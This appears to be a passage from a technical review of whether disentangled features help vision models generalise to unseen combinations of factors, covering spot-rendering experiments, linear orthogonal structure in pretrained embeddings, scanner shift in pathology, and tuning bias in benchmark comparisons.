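The thesis *combinatorial generalisation in machine vision* concludes that disentangled representation learning is "fundamentally unable" to solve this problem. Existing models failed across several data sets and kinds of training, but that does not prove that every disentangled model would fail. It also does not establish whether the learned features were disentangled enough.

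*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian et al., 2025) removed that doubt by giving a network perfectly disentangled inputs. The network receives two coordinates, x and y, and has to draw a blurred spot at that position. The training set leaves out every image with a spot in one square region, so during training the network sees every value of x and every value of y, but not every combination.

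The model failed in the region missing from its training data, whether it received each coordinate as a single number or as a pattern across many units. It typically drew several spots, because it combined training images that had the right x with others that had the right y. Because the inputs were disentangled by design, this is direct evidence that disentangled features are not sufficient for generalising to unseen combinations of coordinates.

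To see where the separation was lost, they measured how each coordinate affects each layer. If J contains the derivatives of a layer's activations with respect to x and y, and g = JᵀJ, their score is

factorisation = 1 − |g_xy| / ( g_xx + g_yy )

The score equals 1 when x and y change the activations in perpendicular directions, and 0.5 at worst. It applies the idea of functional orthogonality to each layer instead of the final image. The score fell in later layers, so the network had mixed the coordinates after receiving them separately.

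Two changes made the network succeed:

1. A different architecture turned each coordinate value into its own picture before combining them. A penalty kept these pictures simple, which encouraged vertical and horizontal stripes. Without the penalty, the network had the lowest error on familiar combinations and the highest on new ones.
2. The original architecture worked when the training images included stripes, each of which showed only one coordinate. For an image N pixels wide, a training set with stripes needed a number of images proportional to N, while one with only spots needed a number proportional to N³. Doubling the width therefore doubled the first number but multiplied the second by eight.

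Both changes affect how the network uses its features, not how disentangled they are at the start. Disentanglement may not be necessary either. In earlier experiments by Träuble and colleagues, a model with entangled features correctly reconstructed combinations that were practically absent from its training data.

The spot experiment is much simpler than a medical task, and it tests a network that turns factors into images, whereas a tumour classifier starts from images. The classifier's encoder is often followed by a single linear layer, which leaves less room to mix the features again, but the encoder still has to produce the right features for a pale tumour absent from its training data.

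In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026) study a network in which only a linear layer follows the disentangled features. The features come in groups, and only one unit in each group can be active. They prove that if the network perfectly solves enough varied tasks, each unit must represent one category of one factor, such as a particular colour. The proof assumes categorical factors and covers every combination of them, but does not require the factors to be independent. They report that the features help with generalisation, although training can fail. In their first experiment, only three of five runs solved the tasks perfectly.

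### The structure of pretrained models

Many developers now start from a large pretrained model instead of training an encoder themselves. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what the features of such a model must look like if a linear classifier is to handle new combinations. They set three requirements:

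- The classifier must be able to represent every combination of concepts.
- After training on any permitted subset of combinations, it must classify all the others correctly.
- Training on a different permitted subset must give the same predicted probabilities.

For concepts with two values, such as tumour or healthy and dark or pale, they prove that the features must then be a sum of one vector per concept:

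z = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k

Changing a concept replaces its vector with another, so the change always moves z by the same amount in the same direction. The directions for different concepts must also be perpendicular. Three concepts give eight combinations, and the theorem covers a classifier that must generalise from any five of them, or from any four made up of one starting combination and the three that differ from it in a single concept.

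The proof has three main steps:

1. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent moves towards the boundary with the widest margin.
2. The requirement of equal probabilities then places every training point exactly on the margin, so changing one concept does not affect the score for another.
3. This is possible only if each concept adds a fixed shift and the shifts are perpendicular.

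Features with this structure are also sufficient for generalisation under the same conditions. This result applies to features that a linear classifier uses directly, so it does not contradict the spot experiment.

This structure doesn't require features to be disentangled in either sense. The theorem makes no assumption about how often each combination occurs, so the features may be dependent. Each concept also doesn't need its own feature, because perpendicular directions stay perpendicular when all the features are rotated. A pretrained model could therefore handle new combinations well without any of the independence that Eastwood and colleagues wanted.

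However, this structure might make per-feature alignment work for another reason. If the scanner acts as one more concept, a new scanner adds the same vector to the features of every patch. If the two hospitals also see the same mix of tissue, subtracting the difference between their average features restores every patch's features exactly. This only requires matching the mean of each feature, even if the features depend strongly on one another.

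Uselis and colleagues found that existing models have only part of this structure. They tested three families of large image models: CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. A sum of concept vectors explained about 40% to 60% of the variation in the features that the linear classifiers used, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The directions for different concepts had an average similarity of about 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular, compared with 0.32 for an untrained network.

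They then trained linear classifiers on 10% of all combinations and tested them on others. On all three data sets, models whose features were closer to a sum of concept vectors were more accurate. This held for much smaller and much larger training sets too. But it is a correlation between models that also differ in size, training data and architecture, so the structure may accompany better models without causing their accuracy.

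The data sets were mostly computer-generated, and none of the tests involved a scanner. In pathology, pretraining alone does not solve the problem. Phikon-v2 had trained on a large number of tissue images, but its features still grouped patches by hospital, as we saw earlier. Pretraining on slides from more scanners could help by exposing the encoder to more kinds of change. To test whether a simple correction would then be enough, a hospital could scan the same slides on two scanners and check whether the features of every patch move by roughly the same vector.

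### Comparisons under equal tuning

Many disentangling methods report higher accuracy than ordinary training on benchmarks such as PACS, but small differences can come from tuning. Suppose a new method is tried with 20 settings that are equally good on average, and chance varies their scores with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will typically score about 1.9 points above the average. If ordinary training gets only one attempt, the new method will seem better even though it is not. On PACS, CIRL's lead over FACT and SIG's lead over iMSDA were both smaller than 1.9 points.

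Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) compared ordinary training with specialised methods for domain generalisation, giving both the same opportunities for tuning, and found that ordinary training did about as well. The published gains of the specialised methods may therefore not be due to their proposed mechanisms, although this result does not rule out that the methods sometimes help.

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) is more positive. It compares 19 methods on synthetic and real data, using more than 85,000 trained models, and finds that some improve on ordinary training. Pretraining and data augmentation, which adds altered versions of the training images, gave large gains in many cases. The noise in the robot experiment and the style changes that provided most of CIRL's improvement are both forms of augmentation. Developers can use pretraining and augmentation without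 making the features independent.

Mason acknowledges that tuning Feature Restoration on labelled target images is a flaw, and an independence penalty would add another setting to tune. For the β-VAEs trained on pairs, reconstruction error was a useful guide to disentanglement and needed no labels. However, disentanglement had little connection with accuracy on the real photographs, so choosing a model by its reconstruction error would not have ensured good transfer.

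Hu and Chen's 2026 comparison gave every method labels for the factors, which developers usually lack. The effect of penalising dependence also varied with the data set, and *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* finds that the best method changes with the data set and the kind of shift. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a ranking from photographs and sketches of objects. It would need to compare methods on slides from several scanners, keeping one scanner out of both training and tuning.
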